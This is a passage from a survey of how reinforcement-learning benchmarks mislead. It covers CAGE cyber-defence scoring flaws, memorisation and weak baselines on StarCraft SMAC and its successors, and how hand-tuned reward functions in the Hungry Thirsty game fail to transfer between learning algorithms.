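Wolk and colleagues consider swapped machines the least likely of their changes in practice, because a defender usually knows some facts about each machine. An unknown route through the network is more realistic, and it caused much smaller losses. However, they also note that even sophisticated organisations struggle to keep an accurate inventory of their machines. An operator can correct an inventory but cannot control which attackers turn up, so a real defender's operation space has to include attackers that nobody has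 scripted.

The ranking was less certain than it appeared in the official results. Second to fifth place were within about half a point of each other. The organisers fixed the simulator's random seed during the evaluation, which gave the six entries 95% confidence intervals of only ±0.6 to ±1.6 points. Wolk and colleagues found that scores varied much more without a fixed seed, because the seed affects how well each decoy works. The order of their own entries seemed to stay much the same, but they did not study this systematically.

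### Treating the network as a graph

In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) give the agent a graph instead of a list with a fixed place for each machine. Every machine is a node, and an edge joins machines that can communicate. Their neural network describes each machine by combining its features with those of its neighbours, and uses the same weights for all machines.

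The comparison covers three versions, all trained with PPO against both attackers. The first puts the descriptions of all machines into a single list in a fixed order before it chooses an action. The second scores every action on each machine separately, so an extra machine only adds more scores to compare. The third does the same but also gives each machine a summary of the whole network, because the second uses information about only the machine and its near neighbours.

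On the original network, the fixed-order version scored −57.30, the second version −62.08 and the third −60.14. King and colleagues then changed the position of every machine in the list. The scores of the second and third versions changed by less than 2%, while the fixed-order version's score fell to −1,950.72, hardly better than random actions (−1,999.41). All three versions used graph layers, so the fixed order must have caused the drop.

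This robustness lowered the score on the original benchmark by a few points. The third version's score of −60.14 would have placed it seventh in the competition, behind several agents that depend on a fixed order. Designers competing on a leaderboard for one network have no reason to accept such a loss, though an operator who regularly adds and replaces machines probably would.

The graph agents also ran on networks of different sizes without retraining. Adding or removing one machine usually changed their scores only slightly, though the second version did worse when a server was removed. Both order-independent versions did considerably worse when eight user machines were added. Some of that drop was to be expected, because the defender then has many more machines to protect.

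In a simpler simulator, King and colleagues trained agents on a single random network and tested them on 50 others of the same size. On networks of 40 machines, the third version scored 0.996 out of 1, against 0.205 for the better of two earlier methods. On networks of ten machines, the second version scored only 0.268, about the same as the better earlier method, which scored 0.251. Using a graph therefore did not guarantee a general policy. King and colleagues suggest that training on a larger network exposed the agents to more varied situations.

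They also slowed B-line and Meander by giving each a 50% chance of doing nothing at each step, but otherwise left their strategies unchanged. The Cardiff agent's losses rose by 1,982% in the worst case, even though a slower attacker should be easier to stop. Its rule for recognising attackers misidentified the slow Meander and selected the specialist for B-line. The graph agent's losses fell by about half against the slow B-line and stayed about the same or fell slightly against the slow Meander.

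King and colleagues attribute this result to the graph. However, they tested the fixed-order version, so the graph agent's advantage cannot come from being independent of the order. It may matter more that the agent used one policy trained against both attackers and had no selector that could choose wrongly. An ordinary PPO policy trained against both attackers would have been a useful comparison.

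Other designs can also let an agent work on more than one network. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) uses graph layers to turn a network of any size into a summary of fixed length, which allowed one trained agent to defend several differently sized parts of a larger network. Hand-crafted inputs can help too. Wolk and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents that observed rough summaries, such as the share of compromised machines, did much better on new networks than agents that observed separate bits for each machine. Hand-crafted designs are more likely to generalise when they rely on knowledge that applies to networks in general rather than to one particular network.

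### A new network for every episode

*Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth challenge, in which five agents work together to defend a large network, each responsible for one part. The number of servers and user machines changes from episode to episode. The benchmark now discourages one kind of overfitting, because a policy can no longer rely on a fixed list of machines.

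King and colleagues entered a graph-based defender, now known as KEEP, which came fifth out of 14 with a score of −193.68, compared with the winner's −113.81. They describe it as the best entry without heuristics, which implies that all four entries above it used some hand-written rules. Random layouts did not remove the need for hand-crafting, but they favoured rules that work on more than one network.

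None of the top four teams released its code or trained agents, so KEEP has become one of two reference defenders for later research. The other is H-MARL Expert, from *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), published after the competition. It divides the defence into subtasks, each with its own policy, and scored −129.53. A variant from the same paper that learns how to choose between the subtasks scored worse, at −181.62.

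Rice, Park and Kwasinski audited the benchmark in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (November 2026). They reran both reference defenders and got averages close to the published ones, so the two scores are genuine. But they found that a score depends on several things besides how well an agent defends the network.

### Orders that the simulator ignores

In the fourth challenge, a Restore takes five steps and a Remove takes three. If an agent gives a new order before its previous action is finished, the simulator drops the order without reporting an error. If the dropped order was a Restore, the simulator still deducts a point, as it does for a Restore that it carries out.

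Under the instructions, agents must wait, and the simulator keeps a "busy flag" that shows whether an agent's action is still running. But this flag is not part of the observation described in the instructions, so the developers of both reference defenders read it in their own wrappers, the code that connects the simulator to the policy. While an agent is busy, these wrappers block any order that could lose a point.

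Rice and colleagues switched off this check in both defenders without changing their policies. Each score in the table is an average over the same 100 simulated networks.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | −187.3 | −136.4 |
| Score without the check | −286.9 | −282.4 |
| Cost of switching it off | 99.6 | 146.0 |
| Additional Restores ordered per episode | 103.5 | 146.0 |

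For H-MARL Expert, the simulator carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes. The attacker gained nothing, and the entire 146-point loss came from penalties for Restores that never happened. For KEEP, these penalties also account for the loss to within a few points, a difference that could be due to chance. H-MARL Expert's lead over KEEP shrank from 50.9 points to 4.5, although neither had become worse at defending the network.

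This is a fault of measurement rather than a failure to generalise. It can also create a weak baseline, because an agent that uses only the documented observation might score many points lower than one whose wrapper reads the flag, and readers could mistake the difference for better learning. Rice and colleagues didn't test an agent built on the documented observation alone, and such an agent could keep track of how long its own actions take.

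The check also affects training. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with and without it, using four random seeds. The version without the check was ahead in every run after 100 updates, but behind in every run from 200 updates onwards. After 400 updates, it was about 250 points behind on average, even when both versions had the check during testing. Rice and colleagues do not know which part of the change caused this, because the check also alters which steps the agent learns from and how it receives credit for long actions.

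The penalty for Restores is a more ordinary problem of documentation. Penalising an action that interrupts a machine's service makes sense, and the second challenge did so openly. The fourth challenge's instructions omit the penalty from their reward tables, though the developers of H-MARL Expert knew about it. The penalty accounts for 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's. KEEP's greater number of Restores accounts for 40.3 of the 50.9 points between them. KEEP would not necessarily catch up if it restored fewer machines, since some of those Restores probably prevented larger losses.

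Hand-crafted restrictions can improve scores even more than the busy check does. Rice and colleagues point to HC-MARL, a 2026 defender that limits its agents' choices according to signs of an intrusion. In its developers' own test, it scored −146.2 with this restriction. Without it, the score fell to −388.5, far worse than either reference defender's. If the developers had compared only the complete systems, HC-MARL's lead would have appeared to come from its new architecture, when it depended on the restriction.

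### Random variation and small leads

Both reference defenders choose their actions partly at random. The official evaluation fixes the random seed for the simulated network but not for the agent's choices, so the same agent can score differently on the same networks. For KEEP, these choices and their consequences account for 88.9% of the variation between episodes.

Rice and colleagues ran each defender with four seeds and 100 episodes per seed. The 95% confidence interval for the average score was −202.6 to −180.1 for KEEP and −140.6 to −122.1 for H-MARL Expert. Both intervals are about 20 points wide, while first and second place in the competition were only 4.65 points apart. If the two leading entries varied as much as KEEP, 100 episodes were too few to show which was better. A rough calculation from KEEP's variation suggests that each entry would need about 1,500 episodes to distinguish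 a lead of that size from chance. The 51-point gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is much larger than this kind of chance variation would explain.

Training introduces more variation. With three seeds, KEEP's recipe (with some faults in the training program repaired) produced agents that scored −316.7, −218.7 and −190.0 after 2,000 updates. The best matched the published agent, but a team that trained only once, with the first seed, would have concluded that the recipe was more than 120 points worse. More training might have narrowed the spread, because two of the three agents were still improving when training stopped.

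### A more damaging attacker

In the audit, Rice and colleagues also adjusted the standard attacker to spend more of its time doing damage that lowers the defender's score. KEEP's average score fell from −187.3 to −1,115.7 and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136.4 to −842.8, so both lost about six times as much as before.

The new attacker was more dangerous by design, so the size of these losses does not measure overfitting. When Rice and colleagues continued training KEEP against it, KEEP regained on average only about 70 of the 928 points it had lost. The attacker may be very hard to stop, or the additional training may have been too short or unsuitable. A simple rule with access to the true state of every machine lost only about 275 points against the same attacker. A much better defence is therefore possible in principle, but the learned agents have to work with incomplete and misleading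 alerts.

Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against eight scripted attackers from another research group, and it scored better against seven of them than against the standard attacker. Its average scores ranged from −98.5 to −205.7. Without another defender for comparison, it is hard to tell how dangerous these attackers were, but KEEP evidently does not always do much worse when the attacker's behaviour changes.

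The competition's organisers tested the top four teams' best agents against stealthier and more aggressive attackers. But Rice and colleagues note that papers citing the leaderboard leave out these results. Three of the five published comparisons they examined rank defenders only against the standard attacker.

They also found that KEEP's training program uses only one network layout, even though the competition tests agents on many. Using one training seed, they compared this with training that changed the layout at every update. The agent trained on one layout scored slightly better on the varied test networks at each of four checkpoints before the 2,000th update. After 2,000 updates, it scored −387.1, while the agent trained on varied layouts scored −316.7. One seed is not enough to establish how much varied training helps, but a shorter experiment would have favoured training on one layout.

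## StarCraft battles: some fixed maps can be won without observing the enemy

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), teams of agents fight small battles in a video game, and every battle on a given map starts the same way. Within a few years of SMAC's release in 2019, the best methods won nearly every battle on most maps. Researchers then found that agents could win many of these battles with almost no information about them, and that much of the apparent progress came from better training settings. One replacement, SMACv2, varies the armies and their positions, and another, SMAC-HARD, varies the enemy's behaviour, all of which SMAC kept fixed.

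### One agent for each unit

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build up an economy and send armies into battle. The SMAC benchmark uses only the battles. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes 14 maps, each with two armies of fixed composition. Each allied unit has its own agent, which observes only what is near that unit. At each step the agent moves, stops or attacks a chosen enemy within range. A script controls the enemy army. The agents share a reward for damage, kills and victory, and the score is the percentage of battles won.

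The maps require different tactics. On one, three Stalkers have to keep retreating and shooting while five Zealots chase them. On the "corridor" map, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings.

During training, a method may use information about the whole map, but in the test each agent has to act on its own observations. Two methods serve as the usual baselines:

- QMIX gives each agent a network that estimates the value of its possible actions. During training, a "mixing network" combines these estimates into one value for the team. Its weights cannot be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent can therefore pick its own highest-valued action, and together these choices have the highest estimated value for the team.
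- MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams. Each agent's policy uses local observations, while a shared network with access to the whole map estimates future reward during training.

Rashid and colleagues listed randomness among SMAC's features. They wrote that the enemy's behaviour differs between runs and that the waiting time between shots varies.

The enemy in SMAC is very simple. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight imitation of SMAC, ran three SMAC maps at different difficulty levels with the same random seed, and the enemy units behaved identically every time. It concluded that the game's built-in AI gives these units no orders. A script in the map file tells them to advance towards a point and attack whatever they meet, and this order never changes.

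### Policies that know only the time

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much the randomness matters by comparing policies that received the usual observations, the agent's identity and the current time step with restricted policies that received only the identity and time step. They trained restricted policies with QMIX only on maps that restricted MAPPO policies had not completely solved.

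| Map | Result without observations |
|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | MAPPO as good as with observations |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | MAPPO as good as with observations |
| 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | MAPPO as good as with observations |
| 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings on each side | MAPPO as good as with observations |
| 8 Marines against 9 | High win rates, but well below those with observations |
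| 27 Marines against 30 | High win rates, but well below those with observations |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well |
| Mixed infantry, 10 units against 12 | QMIX did well |
| 5 Marines against 6 | No good policy |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | No good policy |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | No good policy |
| Corridor | No good policy |

If a battle always starts the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, the agents can win by replaying one good sequence of moves. A policy that receives only the time and the agent's identity can do little else, since it cannot react to a wounded teammate or an enemy that moves differently. When such a policy wins regularly, the battles must be similar enough for a memorised sequence to work. This policy comes from training, unlike the stored Mountain Car policy that Whiteson and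 colleagues imagined, but it is just as useless in a different battle.

The restricted policies still got some information about the battle, because Ellis and colleagues let each agent keep the list of currently valid actions that SMAC provides. An attack is valid only if the enemy is within range, so the list reveals which enemies are near. The agents could learn, for instance, to attack enemy 3 at step 20 if possible and otherwise move forward. The experiment therefore shows that a memorised sequence is enough when the simulator also filters out impossible moves.

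In a second test, Ellis and colleagues hid all observations from a new network and trained it to predict the team values estimated by a normal QMIX system. On every map they tested except 5 Marines against 6, its typical error was below 12% of the average value. Here too, elapsed time alone was evidently a good guide to how the battle would go.

Observations improved the win rate considerably on several maps, and neither result means that normal agents ignore them. But a high score on the easier maps is no evidence that a method can teach agents to react to what they see, which is a large part of what SMAC was meant to test.

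*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) reports the same weakness in a much simpler game, in which four agents earn reward by predicting each other's actions. Agents with observations and memory scored 9.97, and agents with neither still scored 9.23, because the team had settled on a fixed routine. When two scripted players replaced two of the agents, all versions scored below 5. Agents with memory did learn to use their observations when they trained with scripted partners whose routines started at random points, so the learning method could do more than the original game required.

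### Random armies and positions

SMACv2 generates a new battle for every episode. It picks each unit's type at random from three and places the armies either on opposite sides of the map or with the enemies surrounding the allied team. It also replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with more realistic ones for each type of unit. Its 15 scenarios, five for each of the game's three races, have between 5 and 20 allied units. Each scenario is in effect a generalised domain, an idea proposed in 2009 by Shimon Whiteson, a co-author of both SMAC and SMACv2.

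Policies without observations failed on all of these scenarios, even though QMIX and MAPPO did well on some of them. With equal armies, QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half of their battles after 10 million training steps. When the enemy had more units, their win rates were very low, especially with 20 units against 23. *MAGIC* (2026) reports a later experiment in which QMIX won 92.4% of battles on the old map with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side, but only 36.8% in SMACv2's scenario with five Protoss units on each side. MAPPO's win rate fell from 94.1% to 47.5%.

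The agents trained on the new scenarios, so policy overfitting cannot explain these falls in score. The new task is harder because one policy has to handle many different battles, and some randomly drawn battles may be almost impossible to win. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of how much the old scores depended on memorised moves.

SMACv2 still has a limit that Whiteson and colleagues had described for generalised domains. It uses the same unit-type probabilities in training and testing, so test battles are new but come from the same distribution as the training battles.

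### A retuned QMIX

Many methods that reported better scores than QMIX relaxed its rule against negative weights. The rule prevents QMIX from representing some tasks. For example, suppose two agents each choose among three actions. The team earns 12 if both choose the first action, loses 12 if only one does, and earns 0 otherwise. The first action is good or bad depending on the partner's choice, and QMIX may learn to avoid it.

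In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) examined the programs behind these results and found that they differed from QMIX in many other ways. They tuned the following settings:

- the optimiser, which turns errors into changes of the weights (Adam or the older RMSProp);
- the learning rate;
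- the number of recorded battles in each update;
- the number of past battles kept for training;
- λ, which controls how strongly rewards from later steps influence each update;
- the number of steps over which random exploration fades out;
- the width of the networks.

Changing a single setting could greatly affect the results. On the corridor map, switching to the Adam optimiser raised QMIX's win rate by 100 percentage points. With 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots, extending the exploration period from 100,000 to 500,000 steps added 38 points, but extending it to a million made learning collapse.

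The table shows QMIX's win rates (%) with earlier settings, general settings for all maps, and separate settings for each map. The average covers the nine difficult maps for which Hu and colleagues published all three figures.

| Map | Earlier settings | General settings | Settings for each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines against 6 | 84 | 90 | 90 |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
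| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 3 | 75 | 93 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 0 | 84 | 93 |
| Corridor | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of nine maps | 57.9 | 94.3 | 97.3 |

The general settings gave about 92% of the gain from tuning each map separately, whereas half carried over in the experiments of Omi and colleagues. Most of the tuning was therefore not specific to one map. The comparison slightly favours the general settings, because the search for them used two of the nine maps and the map with Hydralisks kept its own exploration period.

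Hu and colleagues then tuned the other methods in the same way. VDN is an older, simpler method that adds up the agents' values. Qatten, QPLEX and WQMIX are successors to QMIX.

| Method | Published average (%) | Average on the seven maps not used in the search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 94.9 | 97.7 |
| Qatten | 92.7 | 97.4 |
| QPLEX | 92.5 | 95.6 |
| VDN | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| WQMIX | 90.5 | 94.6 |

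QMIX has the highest published average, though the averages also include a predator-prey game for every method except Qatten. Most of its lead comes from the map with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots, which Hu and colleagues had used in the search. On the seven other maps, QMIX, Qatten and VDN were practically equal, and most win rates were too close to 100% to separate them. These results don't establish that QMIX is the best method, but they do show that its successors had no visible advantage once all methods received similar tuning, so the earlier comparisons had used a weak baseline.

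Hu and colleagues suggest that QMIX's rule does little harm on SMAC because the reward for damage can be divided among the agents. They expect methods without the rule to do better on tasks where agents' interests conflict.

Their tuning was less fair to LICA, which doesn't use the rule at all and averaged 29.2%. They cut its largest network from about 29.7 million weights to 389,000, and trained LICA for 10 million steps instead of the 64 million in its original tests.

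A similar problem appeared in research on agents that learn only from recorded battles. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024), a simple baseline earned an average reward of 12.36 on good recordings of 5 Marines against 6, while the best of five earlier methods had earned 8.25. The baseline did not beat the earlier methods on every set of recordings.

### Changing the enemy's script

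SMACv2 varies the armies but keeps the simple enemy script. *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how agents exploit it. The enemy units march to where the allied team started. If the team hides, some enemy units get stuck there, and the agents can then kill them one at a time. Many trained teams won this way on the map that pits 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots.

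Deng and colleagues first tested two other enemy scripts with 10 Marines against 11. Enemies attacked the nearest Marine under one script and the weakest under the other. QMIX and MAPPO learned to win almost every battle against either script within two million steps. When each battle used one of the two scripts at random, QMIX won 36.9% of battles and MAPPO won 39.4%.

The two scripts require opposite responses. A wounded Marine should retreat if enemies attack the nearest target, but if they attack the weakest, it should step forward and draw fire while its teammates shoot. With mixed scripts, the agents have to recognise the enemy's strategy during the battle, so some of the fall occurs because the task is harder.

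SMAC-HARD applies this idea to 23 maps, using enemy scripts written with the help of a language model. Deng and colleagues tested agents trained against these scripts for 10 million steps and agents trained only against the original enemy. The table gives their win rates in percent against the new scripts.

| Map | QMIX, trained on new scripts | QMIX, trained on old enemy | MAPPO, trained on new scripts | MAPPO, trained on old enemy |
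|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines on each side | 99.4 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 10.3 |
| 25 Marines on each side | 78.1 | 0.0 | 45.6 | 0.0 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 43.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Corridor | 30.6 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 78.9 | 62.4 | 97.4 | 34.2 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 34.4 | 53.1 | 94.1 | 53.6 |
| 2 Marines against 1 Zealot | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

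With 3 Marines on each side, retraining restored nearly perfect scores, so the old policies had overfitted to the old enemy. With 2 Marines against 1 Zealot, retraining did not help at all, because the task had become much harder. The original Zealot kept turning towards whichever Marine was attacking, so the Marines could distract it by taking turns to attack. The new Zealot pursues a single Marine, which has to flee very precisely while the other shoots.

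After training against the old enemy, all four methods that Deng and colleagues tested in this way lost every battle on 12 of the 23 maps. Such complete failure is surprising, and the new software may contribute to it, since SMAC-HARD also changed the maps to a two-player mode. Testing the old policies against the old script in the new software would help show whether it does.

The old policies did best on some maps where they had to learn a sound tactic to win. Three Stalkers can beat three Zealots by attacking aggressively, but against five they have to retreat and shoot, which also works against other scripts. Deng and colleagues argue that this explains why the old policies' win rates rise with the number of Zealots. MAPPO and QPLEX follow this pattern, but QMIX does best against four Zealots and HAPPO wins only against three.

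### Tuning on the newer versions

Results on SMACv2 from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports significantly higher win rates for its method than for every method it was compared with. The method in *MAGIC* won 66.5% of battles with five Protoss units on each side, 19 percentage points more than MAPPO. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a new method without QMIX's restriction won about as often as QMIX. The paper attributes this to the reward function that SMACv2 inherited from SMAC, which agrees with the explanation by Hu and colleagues.

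*Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) presents a method that did well on the old SMAC maps but not on SMACv2. The paper suggests that its training procedure benefits from seeing the same armies repeatedly. Its SMACv2 runs were also much shorter than the baselines' runs, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

Weak baselines remain a concern. On the corridor map, *MAGIC* won 83.4% of battles and its QMIX baseline won 48.2%, but the retuned QMIX of 2021 had won 100%. Differences in training length or software may explain part of the gap between the two QMIX results, but *MAGIC*'s lead depends heavily on which QMIX it is compared with. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mainly tuned the settings that its own method introduced and kept the baselines' original settings.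 It also used only three maps from SMAC-HARD's mixed-script version.

Other studies also choose subsets. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers three of the 15 SMACv2 scenarios, all with five units on each side, and *MARPO* (2025) uses selected SMAC-HARD maps. Training takes a lot of compute, so a small selection can be reasonable, but it leaves out the larger battles in which a ranking might change. On the original SMAC, *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* (2025) tunes every method separately on every map. This treats the baselines more fairly, but it does not show how any one configuration would perform on an unfamiliar map.

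These examples suggest that researchers have begun to tune methods to the replacement benchmarks too, though they don't show how much of the recent progress this tuning explains. Designers can still adjust settings to SMACv2's public scenarios, even though its random armies prevent agents from memorising one battle. SMAC-HARD's scripts are also public, so agents can learn to beat those particular scripts.

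Researchers have since added more variation. *SLICR* (2026) adds trained enemy teams to SMAC-HARD, and *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the map fixed but changes several aspects of the enemy's behaviour. But more variation does not guarantee that a benchmark tests the intended skill. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 scenarios from several team benchmarks, including versions of SMAC and SMACv2 maps. The scenarios were supposed to require agents to remember what they could no longer see, but memory reliably helped in only 43% of them.

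## Simulated control tasks: reward functions tuned to one learning algorithm

A hand-crafted component can be tuned to a learning algorithm as closely as to a scenario. Designers of simulated control tasks usually adjust the reward function until their own agent learns well, and that function may suit no other agent. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ranked thousands of reward functions under two learning set-ups and found that the rankings had very little in common.

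### Why the training reward differs from the goal

A goal can be easy to score but hard to learn from. A robot that has to put a plug into a socket could receive 1 for success and 0 otherwise, but an untrained robot may never succeed by accident, so it would receive 0 every time and learn nothing. Designers therefore use reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for progress, such as moving the plug closer to the socket.

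*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a formula for the designer's problem, based on a distinction that Singh, Lewis and Barto drew in 2009 between the reward an agent maximises and the score its designer cares about. The best reward function R* is the candidate R that maximises

E[ F(A(R, M)) ]

where A is the learning procedure, which trains a policy in environment M with reward R, and F is the designer's score for that policy. The best reward therefore depends on the learning procedure and the environment as well as the goal.

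One kind of reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every situation s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The first step then adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on. When these terms are summed, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided Φ is zero at the end. The agent can't change its starting point, so the extra reward favours no policy over another. But most designers use simple bonuses without this guarantee, such as +0.2 for picking up a key, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

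Reward designers usually find such bonuses by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had refined their latest reward function this way. Thirteen had changed it because the agent stopped improving at an unsatisfactory level, and seven because the agent had found a loophole. The practitioners judged each revision by training an agent, so the reward gradually came to suit that agent's algorithm and settings.

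### Hungry Thirsty

Booth and colleagues ran their experiments in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls. At each step it moves, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step, an agent that isn't thirsty has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then has to return to the water before it can eat again. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent is fed.

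The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers describe it completely:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

The true score corresponds to the reward [0, 0, 1, 1]. A designer might raise the second number to encourage drinking, or make the first negative to discourage wandering while hungry and thirsty.

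Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted to a learning set-up if another reward function performs worse in that set-up but better on average across a wider range of set-ups. This resembles method overfitting, except that the learner may change while the scenario stays the same.

### The same rewards with other learners

The largest experiment tested Q-learning, a simple lookup-table method, on 5,196 reward functions. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents per reward function for 2,000 episodes and varied either the discount factor γ or the learning rate α. A second experiment compared Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a variant of DQN) and A2C (an older relative of PPO) on 107 reward functions that experts had written by hand.

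They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0.

| Set-ups compared | Reward functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
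| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Even PPO and A2C, the most similar pair, agreed on only about 63% of pairs, where coin tosses would give 50%.

The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] is an extreme case. Over 5,000 episodes, agents trained with DDQN were fed for an average of 232,055 steps, or about 46 of the 200 steps in each episode. Agents trained with A2C averaged 107 steps in total, or about one every 47 episodes. This reward gives 0.2 for every step that the agent is hungry but not thirsty, so the A2C agents may have stayed at the water and never looked for food, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

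Booth and colleagues had picked this reward for its large gap, so they trained 30 more agents with each algorithm. The averages moved closer together, to about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. Much of the original gap was luck, but the remaining difference was statistically significant.

Ten runs per reward make the ranking noisy, which may also have lowered the rank correlations. Correlating two repeats of the same experiment would show by how much. The top ranks were sometimes unreliable. For γ = 0.8, [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] ranked first, but in 1,000 further runs it averaged about 87,700 fed steps, while [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which ranked first for γ = 0.99, averaged 107,300. The latter also did at least as well as the reward that ranked first for γ = 0.5.

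That robust reward is the true score on a different scale, because it gives 0.5 when the agent is fed and −0.05 when it is hungry, regardless of thirst. The unmodified true score was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C. Rewards close to the true score therefore carried over fairly well, but not in every setting. When the learning rate was raised from 0.05 to 0.25, the robust reward, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], averaged about 53,800. Another reward, [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05], averaged 76,700, even though it gives far more for being fed and thirsty than for being fed and not thirsty.

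The score totals fed steps over all of training, so it favours rewards that lead to fast learning, and some low-ranked rewards might eventually have produced good policies. Each algorithm was also run with only one standard set of settings, so the differences between algorithms may partly come from their learning rates. Either way, tuning the reward for one set-up is another form of unequal tuning. It also distorts experiments that remove one component from an agent. If the designer tuned the reward with that component in place, removing it may lower performance even if the component was never an improvement.

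### Thirty experts and the value of standing still

Booth and colleagues studied how people design rewards by giving 30 participants an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. The participants chose the reward, algorithm and settings, watched the true score as the agent trained, and could win a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten. All had research experience with reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates.

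All the available algorithms could learn from the true score alone, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward anyway. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards were valid, meaning that a policy that maximised the reward also achieved the best true score. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 were valid. The other 16 (53%) favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts, even if the agent learned perfectly.

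The usual cause was a misunderstanding about what the agent maximises. In 83% of the sessions, participants judged how good each state was by itself and gave better states higher numbers. One participant gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being thirsty but fed, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, reasoning that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. But a learning agent maximises the sum of rewards over many steps, so a modest reward that it can collect at every step may add up to more than a large reward that takes effort to reach.

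Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the smaller of the study's two grids. A lucky agent walks to the food without becoming thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for ten steps before thirst returns (10 × 1 = 10) and walks back hungry and thirsty (9 × −1 = −9). The trip earns 3.7 in 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. On average, eating does even worse, because the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way to the food. The best policy for this reward is therefore to drink forever, which gives a true score of zero.

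Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water. Yet that participant's own reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], had this fault when food and water were far apart, so a designer who tested them only in neighbouring corners would not have noticed it.

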